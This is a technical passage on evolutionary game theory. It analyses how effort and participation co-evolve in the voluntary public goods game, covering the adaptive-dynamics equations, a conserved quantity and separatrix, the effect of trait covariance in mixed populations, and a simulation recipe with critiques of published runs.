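Non-participants can thus be present without causing cycles. Stock and colleagues found the same in simulations of the standard game, and call non-participants necessary but not sufficient for cycles. With 10,000 players, groups of five and little randomness in copying, the three types coexisted in nearly constant proportions at *r* = 2.5, but at *r* = 3.5 they went through large cycles in which each type became common in turn. They say cycles also require that groups be much smaller than the population, that groups change every round and that any player can be grouped with any other.

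The replicator equation, by contrast, gives cycles at every *r* between 2 and *N*. Stock and colleagues' simulations differ from it in population size, in the copying rule and in what a lone participant earns, so they do not show which of these differences narrows the range of *r* that gives cycles.

### Questions to ask of any such model

- Does the sample size exceed 2, so that groups can shrink without the game disappearing?
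- Does σ stay between 0 and *r* − 1 at every setting the paper reports?
- What does a lone participant earn in the formulas, and does the text agree?
- Do players choose their participation rate or does chance impose it, and can the rate differ between cooperators and defectors?
- What do players know before they join, and does the model charge them for finding out?
- Do non-participants change what participants earn?
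- Does the reported average effort include players who hardly ever join?
- If the cycles appear or vanish, did the authors change one assumption or several?

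## How effort and participation push each other when everyone is alike

In the model of Sasaki and colleagues, two equations describe how effort and participation change in a uniform population. Effort rises only while participation is low, because groups are then small enough that a player's own contribution returns more to them than they put in. Participation rises only while effort is high, because joining then gives a higher payoff than staying out. Some populations cycle indefinitely, and others end up with nobody participating. The examples below use *N* = 5, *r* = 3 and σ = 1 unless otherwise stated.

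### What a rare variant earns

Suppose everyone makes effort *c* and joins with probability *p*, except for a rare variant that makes effort *c*′ and joins with probability *p*′. As in the compulsory game, the variant meets only ordinary players.

Suppose the variant accepts an invitation. With probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹ none of the other invited players joins, and the variant earns σ. At least one of them joins with probability *w* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹. If the variant then made the same effort as its partners, every participant would earn (*r* − 1)*c*. With effort *c*′ instead, it contributes *c*′ − *c* more and gets back a fraction *r*/*S* of the difference, so its payoff changes by −(*c*′ − *c*)(1 − *r*/*S*).

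The group size *S* varies from game to game, so this change has to be averaged. The average of 1 − *r*/*S* is the defector's advantage *F* from the three-type game, evaluated at 1 − *p*. The same function appears because an invited player cannot tell whether a share *p* of the population always joins or everyone joins with probability *p*. The variant's average payoff from joining is therefore

σ(1 − *w*) + (*r* − 1)*cw* − (*c*′ − *c*)*F*(1 − *p*).

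Now define *c*_Q = σ/(*r* − 1), the effort at which participants earn exactly σ. Replacing σ by (*r* − 1)*c*_Q in the difference between joining and staying out, and remembering that the variant joins with probability *p*′ and otherwise earns σ, gives

variant's payoff = σ + *p*′[*w*(*r* − 1)(*c* − *c*_Q) − (*c*′ − *c*)*F*(1 − *p*)].

The population's own average payoff follows by setting *c*′ = *c* and *p*′ = *p*. Subtracting it leaves

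invasion fitness = (*p*′ − *p*)*w*(*r* − 1)(*c* − *c*_Q) − *p*′(*c*′ − *c*)*F*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the effect of joining more or less often than others, and the second is the effect of contributing more or less. For example, players in a population with *c* = 0.7 and *p* = 0.7 earn 1.278 on average. A variant that cuts its effort to 0.6 earns 1.289, and one that keeps its effort but joins 80 percent of the time earns 1.317. A variant that does both earns 1.330. Its gain is slightly larger than the other two combined, because a player saves on effort only when joining, and this variant joins more often.

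### The two equations

The selection gradient now has two slopes, one for each trait. If the population moves along it, the rates of change of effort and participation are

d*c*/d*t* = −*pF*(1 − *p*)

d*p*/d*t* = (*r* − 1)(*c* − *c*_Q)[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹].

Sasaki and colleagues published these equations in 2008 and analysed them fully in 2015. Effort does not appear in the first equation, so selection on effort is equally strong whether players contribute a lot or a little. In the second, the current level of participation affects only how fast participation changes, and whether it rises or falls depends on whether effort is above or below *c*_Q.

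The equations assume that exploration is rare and proceeds in small steps. Brännström and colleagues explain that under these conditions a trait changes at a rate equal to its selection gradient times half the product of the mutation rate, the variance of mutations and the population size. The factor of one half appears because only about half of mutations go in the favourable direction. Sasaki and colleagues set the whole coefficient multiplying the gradient to 1 for both traits, so the unit of time is arbitrary and only the relative speeds of the two traits are meaningful.

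### Where the balance point lies

Both rates are zero at the balance point, *Q*, where *c* = *c*_Q and *F*(1 − *p*) = 0. The second condition has a simple meaning. Multiplying *F*(1 − *p*) by *Np* and rearranging gives

*NpF*(1 − *p*) = (probability that a game takes place) × (average number of participants in such games − *r*).

Effort therefore falls when games have more than *r* participants on average and rises when they have fewer. Ginsberg and Fu found the same threshold for a large population in which players miss games by chance rather than by choice. Here, the participation rate also changes, so a population can cross the threshold in either direction.

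In the example, *Q* lies at an effort of 0.5 and a participation rate of about 0.539. On average, 2.69 of the five invited players accept, and the games that take place average exactly 3 participants.

This interpretation also explains why *Q* moves with *N* and *r*. If more players are invited, each must join less often to keep the average at *r*, so the participation rate at *Q* drops from 0.54 to 0.24 when *N* rises from 5 to 10. If *r* rises from 3 to 4, games can be larger before effort starts to fall, and the participation rate rises to 0.80. The effort at *Q* equals the share of cooperators among participants at the balance point of the three-type game, so it responds to *r* and σ in the same way. It falls from 0.5 to 0.33 when *r* rises from 3 to 4. At *r* = 3, raising σ to 1.5 increases it to 0.75 without affecting participation.

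### Four directions of change

The lines *c* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.539 divide all possible populations into four regions. The equations give these rates of change at one point in each:

| Effort | Participation rate | Change in effort | Change in participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.11 | +0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.06 | −0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.06 | +0.30 |

In the first row, players contribute enough to make joining attractive, so participation rises. But groups are large, so anyone who cuts their effort gains. Once effort falls below 0.5, players earn more by staying out, as in the second row, and participation falls too. Groups eventually become so small that players gain by contributing more, and effort recovers while participation is still falling. If effort gets back above 0.5 in time, participation rises again and the population returns to where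 it started.

Participation changes three to five times as fast as effort at these points, so it varies more widely. A population that starts with effort and participation both at 0.6 moves around a loop, with effort varying between 0.39 and 0.61 and participation between 0.30 and 0.72.

On this loop, all players have the same traits at any moment, and those traits change over time. In the three-type game, each type keeps its behaviour and only the number of players of each type changes.

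### A quantity that stays constant

The gradient at four points cannot show whether a path closes, spirals inwards or spirals outwards. As in the three-type game, the proof relies on a quantity that does not change as the population moves. Dividing both equations by *w* changes the speed of the population but not its path, provided that *p* is above zero. The equations become

rate of change of *c* = −*g*(*p*), where *g*(*p*) = *pF*(1 − *p*)/*w*

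rate of change of *p* = (*r* − 1)(*c* − *c*_Q).

Let *G*(*p*) be the area under *g* between 0 and *p*, counted as negative where *g* is negative. The conserved quantity is

*H* = ½(*r* − 1)(*c* − *c*_Q)² + *G*(*p*).

As the population moves, the first term changes at the rate −(*r* − 1)(*c* − *c*_Q)*g*(*p*) and the second at the opposite rate, so *H* stays the same. With *r* = 3, the first term is (*c* − 0.5)².

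For *r* above 2, *H* is lowest at *Q* and increases in every direction from there, like the inside of a bowl. A population moves along a contour line of this bowl. The lowest point of the bowl's rim is (*c*_Q, 0), where *H* is zero. Contour lines with *H* below zero are closed loops around *Q*, and those with *H* above zero run into the line *p* = 0, where nobody takes part.

The point (*c*_Q, 0) is a saddle, so paths approach it from one direction and leave in another. Sasaki and colleagues show this by approximating the rescaled equations near the point. A small deviation in participation changes effort at *r*/2 − 1 times its size, and a small deviation in effort changes participation at *r* − 1 times its size. If *r* is greater than 2, both factors are positive, so some combinations of the two deviations grow and others shrink, at the rate √[(*r* − 1)(*r*/2 − 1)], which is 1 in the example.

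*H* depends only on the square of *c* − *c*_Q, so every path is symmetric about the line *c* = *c*_Q. The path that leaves the saddle on the right therefore comes back to it on the left. This path is the separatrix, the boundary between populations that cycle and those that do not.

### Which populations cycle for ever

With *r* = 3, a population lies inside the separatrix if (*c* − 0.5)² is less than −*G*(*p*). Numerical integration gives *G* = −0.0261 at the balance participation rate. The square root of 0.0261 is about 0.16, so at that rate only populations with an effort between 0.34 and 0.66 cycle for ever. The range is narrower at other participation rates:

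| Participation rate | Efforts from which the population cycles |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| Above 0.81 | None |

These populations make up about 18 percent of all combinations of effort and participation. In the three-type game, by contrast, every population that contains all three types cycles when *r* is between 2 and *N*.

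Changing the exit payoff σ shifts the pattern sideways without altering its width, because σ affects *H* only through *c*_Q. With σ = 1.5, the range at the balance participation rate is 0.59 to 0.91. A population of modest contributors can therefore leave the cycling region when the exit payoff rises, even though effort at the balance point is higher.

Here are the paths from four starting points:

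| Starting effort and participation | Lowest effort | Highest participation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.72 | Repeats the loop for ever |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.90 | Participation goes to zero, with effort at 0.35 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Participation goes to zero, with effort at 0.34 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.21 | 1.00 | Participation goes to zero, with effort at 0.26 |

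The path from (0.7, 0.7) makes most of a loop. Participation climbs to 90 percent while effort drops to 0.5, and then both fall. Sasaki and colleagues use four points on this path to illustrate which variants can invade: (0.7, 0.7), (0.3, 0.7), (0.296, 0.361) and (0.704, 0.361). *H* is about 0.0225 at all four, which is above zero, so the path never closes.

On the last part of the path, effort is rising again, but too slowly for the population to recover. When participation *p* is low, effort rises at a rate of only about 2*p*², because players who rarely join gain little from changing what they contribute. Participation falls at a rate proportional to *p*, which is much faster when *p* is small, so players stop joining before effort gets back to 0.5.

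The outcome can also depend on the starting point in models with fixed types. *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (2025) studies two groups of cooperators, defectors and non-participants who copy only members of their own group. Depending on the initial mix, the population spirals towards a steady mixture, repeats a closed loop or approaches a cycle in which one type after another takes over almost completely.

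### Full participation as a limit

Participation cannot exceed 100 percent. Sasaki and colleagues assume that a population that reaches this or any other limit moves along it until selection points inwards again. If everyone always joins and contributes everything, participation stays at 100 percent while effort falls from 1 to 0.5, because joining still gives a higher payoff than staying out. Below 0.5, players begin to leave, and the population follows the path through (0.5, 1). Every population that reaches full participation goes on to follow this same path.

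With *r* = 3, *G*(1) is 0.058, so the point (0.5, 1) lies outside the separatrix and all of these populations end up with nobody taking part. But *G*(1) decreases in proportion to *r*, and for *N* = 5 it becomes negative when *r* exceeds about 3.4. A population that reaches full participation then ends up on a closed loop. At *r* = 4, effort on the loop varies between 0.22 and 0.45, and participation between 0.57 and 1. At this value of *r*, any population that starts with effort above 0.33 and some participation cycles for ever, including one that starts at (0.7, 0.7).

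A higher return factor therefore lowers the average effort around which the population cycles but makes cooperation less likely to disappear, a benefit that the position of *Q* alone does not show.

The same starting point can also lead to different outcomes depending on the rule for lone participants. If a player who turns up alone can carry out the project and earn (*r* − 1)*c*, then *H* has the same form but a different *G*. In the example, the cycling region at its widest then covers efforts from 0.22 to 0.78 and includes both (0.7, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.3). Populations that reach full participation cycle for ever if the return factor is above a threshold, which falls from about 3.4 to exactly (*N* + 1)/2, or 3, under this rule.

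### When the return factor is 2 or less

If *r* is at most 2 and a lone participant earns σ, *F*(1 − *p*) is positive at every participation rate above zero. Effort can then only fall, and *Q* does not exist. Participation still rises while effort is above *c*_Q, so a single burst of cooperation is possible.

When *r* = 1.8 and σ = 0.4, *c*_Q is again 0.5. In a population that starts with an effort of 0.9 and a participation rate of 0.1, participation first rises to 63 percent. By then effort has fallen to 0.5, and participation declines to zero while effort falls further, to 0.10. If everyone starts by contributing everything and always joining, effort reaches zero while players still accept about 82 percent of invitations, and participation then keeps falling until nobody joins.

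Ginsberg and Fu find similar adaptive dynamics for two invited players in a finite population of *n*. Their players differ in the probability of contributing, which has the same effect on average payoffs as graded effort. Participation again rises only if this probability is above σ/(*r* − 1). The probability of contributing rises only if *r* exceeds 2(*n* − 1)/(*n* − 2), which is 2.67 in a population of five and 2.02 in a population of 100. The threshold exceeds 2 because a contributor in a small population helps one of its few direct competitors. Ginsberg and Fu obtained these formulas for one strength of selection and conjecture that they hold for others.

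With two invited players, effort moves in the same direction at every participation rate, so effort and participation cannot cycle. Below the threshold, populations end up with nobody joining or nobody contributing.

### Why nobody gains in the long run

At *Q*, each participant earns (*r* − 1)*c*_Q, which is σ, so joining the project is no better than staying out.

Populations on a closed loop do no better on average. Comparing the formula for the population's average payoff with the equation for participation gives

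average payoff = σ + *p* × d*p*/d*t*.

Players therefore earn more than σ exactly when participation is rising and less when it is falling. The difference from σ, added up over time, equals half the change in *p*². This change is zero over a full loop, so the time average is σ, as it is for the cycles in the three-type game. The total difference is also close to zero for a single burst that starts and ends with almost nobody taking part. A population that starts at (0.7, 0.7) and ends with nobody joining earns less in total than if everyone had stayed out.

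The formula fails only while everyone participates. Participation then stays constant even though joining yields a higher payoff than staying out, so players earn more than σ until effort falls to *c*_Q.

### Equilibria that variants can invade

If everyone is at *Q*, a variant earns σ whatever its effort and participation rate, because both terms of its invasion fitness are zero. A player who changes neither gains nor loses, so *Q* is a Nash equilibrium. This neutrality arises when invasion fitness is linear in the variant's trait, and Brännström and colleagues link it to the Bishop–Cannings theorem.

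Whether *Q* is evolutionarily stable therefore depends on what happens when there are enough variants to affect average payoffs. Under Maynard Smith and Price's definition, if a variant does as well as everyone else while it is rare, the established strategy must earn more than the variant once the variant becomes slightly more common.

*Q* fails this test. Suppose 10 percent of players switch from *Q* to (0.7, 0.7). They raise the average effort in the groups they join, so joining now pays better than staying out, and they join more often than the others. They earn 1.032 on average and the others earn 1.026, so the variants spread. Variants who contribute less and join less also spread. They lower the average effort, so joining pays worse than staying out, and they stay out more often than the others. If 10 percent of players switch to (0.3, 0.3), they earn 0.992 on average and the others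 earn 0.988.

Variants who join more often but contribute less do not spread at the expense of *Q*. When 10 percent of players are at (0.3, 0.7), these variants earn 0.968 and the rest earn 0.974. Sasaki and colleagues correctly conclude that *Q* is not evolutionarily stable, but in one step of their argument they say that *Q* earns less than such variants in a population made up of them, when by their own formula for invasion fitness it earns more.

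The Nash equilibria on the line *p* = 0 are not evolutionarily stable either. If 10 percent of players join half the time with an effort of 0.7, they sometimes meet each other and earn 1.037 on average, compared with 1 for those who never join. Any variant that sometimes joins with an effort above *c*_Q can take over in this way.

Small steps do not always lead to such a variant. Sasaki and colleagues show that a small amount of participation grows or shrinks at the rate (*N* − 1)[(*r* − 1)*c* − σ], which in the example is +1.6 at an effort of 0.7 and −1.6 at 0.3. States in which nobody joins are therefore stable against small changes if effort is below 0.5 and unstable if it is above. A population in the stable range can still escape if one player's traits change by a large amount in a single step, or if effort drifts randomly above 0.5 among people who never join, which allows participation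 to grow again.

### Exploration that favours one trait

The shape of the closed loops and the size of the cycling region also depend on how players explore. If effort and participation vary by different amounts, each rate of change has its own coefficient. The two terms of *H* then need different weights, but a conserved quantity still exists and the loops remain closed. The width of the cycling region is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the variance in effort to the variance in participation. When the variances are equal, efforts at the balance participation rate range from 0.34 to 0.66. If exploration in effort has four times the variance of exploration in participation, the range widens to 0.18–0.82. If it has a quarter of the variance, the range narrows to 0.42–0.58.

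Near *Q*, the population loops back to its starting point only if the changes players try in effort and participation are uncorrelated. If players who try a higher effort also tend to try a higher participation rate, selection on one trait moves the other in the same direction, and the population spirals away from *Q*. If players who try a higher effort tend to join less often, the population spirals in towards *Q*. Setting the correlation to zero is therefore a substantive assumption.

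Selection also weakens as a population approaches *Q*, since both slopes shrink toward zero. New variants can then appear before earlier ones have taken over or died out, as Sasaki and colleagues note. When this happens, the population no longer has a single effort and participation rate, so the equations for a uniform population cannot predict how it will evolve.

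## What happens when individuals differ

When new variants appear before earlier ones have died out, a population contains many combinations of effort and participation at once. The payoff formula for a uniform population still works, because any mixed population affects a newcomer exactly as one particular uniform population would. A uniform population near the balance point *Q* circles it forever, whereas in simulations by Sasaki and colleagues, a population of slightly different players eventually reaches *Q*, spreads out into very different strategies, and then becomes nearly uniform again. The examples again use *N* = 5, *r* = 3 and σ = 1, so *Q* lies at an effort of 0.5 and a participation rate of 0.539.

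### The uniform population behind a mixed one

A newcomer's payoff depends on how many of the other invited players join and how much they contribute. Each invited player is a random member of the population and joins with probability *p̄*, the average participation rate. The number of participants therefore has the same distribution as if everyone joined with probability *p̄*.

The players who turn up are not a random sample of the population, because those with high participation rates turn up more often. Their average effort is the participation-weighted effort,

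*c*\* = (average of *p* × *c* over all players)/*p̄*.

Because returns are proportional to the pool, a partner's effort adds the same amount to everyone's share whatever the others contribute, so only the partners' average effort matters. This reasoning does not hold when returns are nonlinear.

For example, let half the population be at (1, 0.3), full contributors who join 30 percent of the time, and the other half at (0.2, 0.7). Average effort is 0.6 and average participation is 0.5. But of every ten players who join, three contribute 1 and seven contribute 0.2, so the participation-weighted effort is 0.44. A newcomer does exactly as well here as in a uniform population at (0.44, 0.5).

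Using the plain average would give the wrong prediction about participation. In a uniform population with an effort of 0.6 and a participation rate of 0.5, a player who accepts an invitation and contributes as much as the others earns 1.19 on average, more than the exit payoff of 1. At an effort of 0.44, the same player earns 0.89 and would do better to stay out.

The general formula is the one for a uniform population, with *c*\* and *p̄* in place of *c* and *p*. A player with effort *c*′ and participation rate *p*′ earns

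σ + *p*′[*w*(*r* − 1)(*c*\* − *c*_Q) − (*c*′ − *c*\*)*F*(1 − *p̄*)],

where *w* is the probability that at least one other invited player joins and *F* is the defector's advantage. Sasaki and colleagues prove this for any finite number of strategies, and show that the population's average payoff also equals that of its uniform counterpart.

The difference between the two measures of effort has a simple form:

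*c*\* = average effort + Cov/*p̄*.

Cov is the covariance of effort and participation across players. It is positive if players who contribute more also tend to join more often, and negative if they tend to join less often. In the example it is −0.08, and adding −0.08/0.5 = −0.16 to 0.6 gives 0.44.

### When two strategies coexist

In the example, full contributors at first earn 0.973 on average and low contributors 0.915. Joining is worse than staying out, and full contributors earn more because they join less often. As others copy them, the participation-weighted effort rises until joining is worthwhile again, which helps the low contributors, who join more. The mixture settles when about 64 percent of players are full contributors, and both strategies then earn 1.037.

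Two strategies coexist if each can invade a population of the other. Sasaki and colleagues show that this is possible only if the strategy with more effort participates less often, as when defectors participate more often than cooperators. If the strategy with more effort also participates more often, any mixture that gives both the same payoff is unstable.

| First strategy (effort, participation) | Second strategy | Outcome |
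|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.7) | Both persist, with about 64% using the first |
| (1, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.3) | The first wins if it starts above about 11%, otherwise the second |
| (0.9, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.9) | The second takes over |

The last row shows that the opposite ordering of effort and participation is necessary but not sufficient. Both strategies have high effort, so joining is better than staying out in any mixture of the two, and the players who join 90 percent of the time always do better.

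These strategies are far apart. Small steps usually produce variants that either replace the current strategy or die out, depending on whether they lie ahead of the population on its path or behind it. A variant can coexist with the current strategy only if it lies almost exactly to the side, at right angles to the direction of movement, where its advantage is close to zero. What happens there depends on the population's position relative to *Q*:

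| Effort | Participation | Movement of the population | Variants to the side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above *Q* | Above *Q* | Effort falls, participation rises | More of both, or less of both | Neither can invade the other |
| Below *Q* | Above *Q* | Both fall | More of one, less of the other | Each can invade the other |
| Below *Q* | Below *Q* | Effort rises, participation falls | More of both, or less of both | Neither can invade the other |
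| Above *Q* | Below *Q* | Both rise | More of one, less of the other | Each can invade the other |

For example, the strategies (0.3, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.67) can invade each other. With (0.7, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.725), whichever is already common keeps the other out.

This biases a population toward negative covariance as it travels around the loop. Sideways variation can last on two of the four stretches, where it makes the covariance negative. On the other two it would make the covariance positive, but selection tends to remove it.

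*On the importance of evolving phenotype distributions on evolutionary diversification* (Henriques, Ito and colleagues, 2021) gives independent evidence that moving populations spread sideways. It reports simulations of players who contribute to two separate joint projects. As the population moved towards an equilibrium, it accumulated variation at right angles to its path, and this influenced the direction in which it later split. Selection drives that split because the equilibrium is a true branching point, unlike *Q*. But the sideways variation appears before the population reaches the equilibrium, and in both games it is missed by theory that treats the population as uniform.

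### Negative covariance makes *Q* attract

By approximating the dynamics near *Q*, Sasaki and colleagues prove that *Q* attracts a mixed population if effort and participation covary negatively and repels it if they covary positively. The conserved quantity *H* from the uniform case gives the same result more directly.

First, take the selection gradient for each player separately and average it over the population. A player who joins with probability *p*ᵢ gains from extra effort at the rate −*p*ᵢ*F*(1 − *p̄*), which averages to −*p̄F*(1 − *p̄*), as in a uniform population. The gain from joining more often is different, because it depends on the player's own effort. When groups are large and *F* is positive, those who contribute more than their typical partner gain less from joining. Averaging over everyone gives

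rate of change of *c*\* = −*p̄F*(1 − *p̄*)

rate of change of *p̄* = (*r* − 1)(*c*\* − *c*_Q)*w* + *F*(1 − *p̄*)Cov/*p̄*.

Only the last term is new. If the covariance is negative, this term damps swings in participation. When participation is above its value at *Q*, *F* is positive and the term lowers participation. When participation is below that value, *F* is negative and the term raises it. If the covariance is positive, the term has the opposite effect and amplifies every swing.

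Next, calculate how *H* changes along the path. In a uniform population its two parts cancel exactly, and here a remainder is left:

rate of change of *H* = *F*(1 − *p̄*)² × Cov/*w*.

The square and *w* are both positive, so if the covariance is negative, *H* falls and the population converges to *Q*, where *H* is lowest. If the covariance is positive, *H* rises and the population moves away from *Q*. *H* stops changing for a moment whenever participation equals its value at *Q*, but unless effort is also at its value there, participation keeps changing and *H* starts changing again.

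The effect can be strong. If two equally large clusters differ by 0.5 in effort and 0.4 in participation, and the high contributors join less, the covariance between effort and participation is −0.05, and each loop near *Q* is about a quarter smaller than the one before.

The middle of the argument differs from the original paper because Sasaki and colleagues track the plain average effort. On that measure, a negative covariance pulls the population inwards when participation is high but outwards when it is low. With the participation-weighted effort used here, the pull is inwards in both cases, which agrees with their theorem.

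The proof simplifies by holding the gap between *c*\* and the plain average fixed while the population moves, and by counting only the small changes that players try, not copying between strategies already present. In a tight cloud, such copying has an effect of the same sign, for the same reason that correlated exploration does in a uniform population. For a cloud with distant clusters, the theorem predicts the direction of the effect well but its size poorly.

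### Why the cloud spreads

Every strategy earns σ on average in a mixed population whose participation-weighted effort and average participation match *Q*, just as in a uniform population at *Q*. Players therefore have no lasting reason to copy one strategy over another, and exploration spreads their strategies out in all directions.

*Evolutionary Optimisation Models and Matrix Games* (Meszéna, Kisdi and colleagues, 2001) describes the same neutrality in classical games with a fixed table of payoffs. An evolutionarily stable mixture in those games is still secure because, unlike *Q*, it can invade any strategy that replaces it.

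Selection therefore controls only two averages, participation-weighted effort and average participation. If slightly too many players join often and contribute little, they earn less than the rest and their number falls. Any mixture with the right values of both averages does as well as any other, so chance determines which one the population has.

One such mixture is two-thirds full contributors, who accept 40 percent of invitations, and one-third free riders, who accept 81 percent. Half of all participants are then contributors, as at the balance point of the three-type game. The covariance is −0.09, so this mixture is also stable. If the two groups were equally large and joined equally often, the averages would still match *Q*, but the covariance would be zero and nothing would dampen a disturbance.

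This kind of split is not evolutionary branching, because the two groups wander apart without any advantage.

### How to run the simulation

The recipe of Sasaki and colleagues uses 10,000 players, an exploration probability of 0.001 and exploration steps with a standard deviation of 0.005.

1. Give every player an effort and a participation rate. One published run starts with everyone at (0, 0), another with everyone at *Q*.
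2. Pick a player at random and invite four others at random. Each of the five joins with their own probability. If the chosen player and at least one other join, the payoff is 3/*S* times the participants' total effort, minus the player's own effort. Otherwise it is 1.
3. Pick a second player, the model, and work out a payoff in the same way with four newly drawn partners.
4. If the model earned more, the first player copies both of the model's traits with a probability equal to the difference divided by 2.8, the largest difference possible at these settings.
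5. With probability 0.001, the first player then explores, which means drawing a new value for each trait from a normal distribution centred on the current one.
6. Return to step 2.

The recipe doesn't specify how to handle draws below 0 or above 1, and this choice matters most when nobody participates. If the program sets negative draws to 0, about half of the individuals who explore still never participate, whereas if it reflects those draws into the permitted range, all who explore begin to participate occasionally.

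When nobody joins, everyone earns 1, and nobody copies anyone because step 4 only allows copying a player who earned more. Traulsen and colleagues use a coin toss when payoffs are equal. Without it, a second participant has to come from exploration.

The unit of time is a bigger problem. Sasaki and colleagues report times in steps without defining how many updates a step contains. One update per player would be too few at the stated settings, because effort reaches 0.5 within the first 14,500 steps of the run that starts at (0, 0). In that time a player would explore about 15 times, and the changes would add up to only about 0.06 even if they all went in the same direction. Under those settings, even the most extreme of 10,000 players would need several hundred explorations to reach 0.5, or several hundred thousand updates per player and several billion in total. Either a step contains many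 updates per player or the exploration was wider than stated. The reported times are therefore useful for comparing phases, but anyone who repeats the simulation may need a much longer run than the step counts suggest.

### Two published runs

The run that starts with everyone at (0, 0) goes through these phases:

| Steps | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 14,500 | Effort drifts upwards while almost nobody joins. A variant with an effort above 0.5 then takes over, and the population makes one wide loop and returns to non-participation. |
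| Up to about 70,000 | More drift and further loops, ending close to *Q* |
| 70,000 to 90,000 | The population stays near *Q*. Its diversity grows and shrinks again without becoming large. |
| 90,000 to 110,000 | A second period of loops, again ending close to *Q* |
| 110,000 to 114,530 | Diversity grows, the cloud splits into distant clusters, and the population collapses to near uniformity. |

Once some players' effort has drifted to 0.5, a variant with slightly more effort and a positive participation rate can spread. It quickly replaces the scattered population with a nearly uniform one, which starts to follow the loops the equations predict.

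Which loop the population follows depends on which variant happened to spread. On a wide loop, participation falls to zero again and the drift starts over, while on a narrower one, the small amount of variation in the population draws it towards *Q*. In the numerical experiments of Sasaki and colleagues, the population always reached *Q* eventually, whereas under the equations for a uniform population it never does.

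The cloud of strategies that formed after step 110,000 ranged from low effort and high participation to high effort and low participation. Then the cluster at the high-effort end died out by chance. That cluster had accounted for most of the negative covariance between effort and participation, and the covariance among the remaining strategies was positive. The diversity disappeared between the snapshots at steps 114,490 and 114,530, a tiny fraction of the time it took to build up.

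The run that starts at *Q* skips the drift and the loops. By step 12,500 the population had formed two clusters on opposite sides of *Q*, which later separated almost completely into players who contributed everything and players who contributed nothing. In this way, a population that begins with one moderate strategy can evolve the cooperators and defectors that simpler models assume from the start. In their 2008 paper, Sasaki and colleagues had said they wanted to study the origin of such types, and had predicted that drift would govern the dynamics near *Q*.

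The two clusters lasted for more than 30,000 steps, and the covariance was negative throughout. After step 35,000 the high-effort cluster became more spread out. The low-effort cluster later vanished, and by step 42,300 the population was nearly uniform again, close to *Q*. After the other collapse described above, the population can end up far from *Q* and begin a new period of loops.

A spread-out cluster is dangerous for the rest of the population because the covariance among its members can be positive even while the covariance across the whole population is negative. Fluctuations then grow within that cluster, and if they wipe out a cluster elsewhere, only the cluster with positive covariance may remain. The theory explains why the population collapses once its covariance turns positive, but it does not predict when a chance event will make that happen.

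A similar cycle appears in *Evolutionary branching and consistency in human cooperation* (2023), where players have three separate probabilities of cooperating over two rounds. The population splits into volunteers and free riders, one branch collapses, and the remaining players evolve back to the point where the split began. The split lasts if players' behaviour in the two rounds is correlated, even imperfectly. Selection causes the split in that model, so the parallel with *Q* is limited to what happens afterwards, when a relationship between traits determines whether two groups can persist.

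### Exploration and population size

Sasaki and colleagues found both loops and clouds at settings close to the original ones, including an exploration probability as high as 0.05. More frequent exploration or larger steps make the cloud more pronounced but change the loops little. This fits the theory, because selection drives the loops at any small amount of variation, while the cloud grows only as fast as players explore.

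Neither published run shows how long any phase typically lasts. *Two-dimensional adaptive dynamics of evolutionary public goods games* (Johnson, Altrock and Kimmel, 2021) shows how much timing can vary in a related model, where players differ in their contribution and in the number of neighbours they share with. Six runs with 1,000 players and identical starting conditions all split into high and low contributors, but at different times. Smaller populations sometimes did not split, or lost one of the two groups afterwards. With 150 players, the population split reliably but one group occasionally died out. Selection favours the split in that game, whereas nothing favours it at *Q*, so the timing at *Q* is likely to be at least as variable.

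### How a run can mislead

Plotting only the averages hides the most unusual part of the dynamics, because average participation near 0.54 and average effort somewhat above 0.5 could come from a population of moderate contributors or from one divided into full contributors and free riders. In the mixture with two thirds full contributors, average effort across the whole population is 0.67, but participants contribute 0.5 on average and everyone earns the exit payoff, so the higher figure is not a sign of successful cooperation.

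A plot should therefore also show the participation-weighted effort, the spread of each trait, the covariance between the traits, and snapshots of all the strategies. Smoothing also needs care. Sasaki and colleagues plot the correlation as a moving average over 100 steps, longer than the 40 steps between the snapshots before and after the collapse.

Counting clusters by eye is unreliable when there are many runs. Johnson and colleagues use *k*-means, an algorithm that divides players into a preset number of groups by assigning each player to the group with the nearest average. They set the number to two. The algorithm returns two groups even for a single compact cloud, so they count a split only when the groups' average contributions differ by at least 0.2. The clouds around *Q* can contain more than two clusters, so the method Henriques and colleagues use would suit them better, because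 it is based on the density of points and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.

Runs that stop early can lead to very different conclusions, depending on when they end. A run from (0, 0) shows a population that never cooperates if it ends before effort reaches 0.5, and drift and loops but no cloud if it ends at 60,000 steps. The run from *Q* would suggest that cooperators and defectors coexist permanently if it ended at step 35,000, but they were gone 7,300 steps later.

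The starting point matters for the same reason. A population that starts at zero participation first drifts for a long time, and the length of that drift depends on how exploration works and is a poor measure of the strength of selection. A population that starts at *Q* skips the loops, so the run cannot show whether it would reach *Q* from elsewhere. A start such as (0.6, 0.6) puts the population on a predicted closed loop from the first step, which makes it the clearest test of whether variation draws a population inwards.

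## Choosing the imitation rule: copying a number or copying a type

Two models of the voluntary game can use the same payoff formula and still evolve differently, because players copy different things. Players copy a whole type when there are three fixed types, but when traits are graded they copy two numbers, and may do so inexactly, one at a time, or only partway. The examples again use *N* = 5, *r* = 3 and σ = 1 unless otherwise stated.

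### The same payoffs at different speeds

Suppose a share *p* of the population always joins, and a share *f* of those who join are cooperators. By the mapping for mixed populations, a newcomer earns the same there as in a uniform population with effort *f* and participation rate *p*. The two populations still change at different rates. With *w* for the probability that a player who joins finds a partner, the equations are:

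| | Three types | Uniform population with graded traits |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | d*f*/d*t* = −*f*(1 − *f*)*F*(1 − *p*) | d*c*/d*t* = −*pF*(1 − *p*) |
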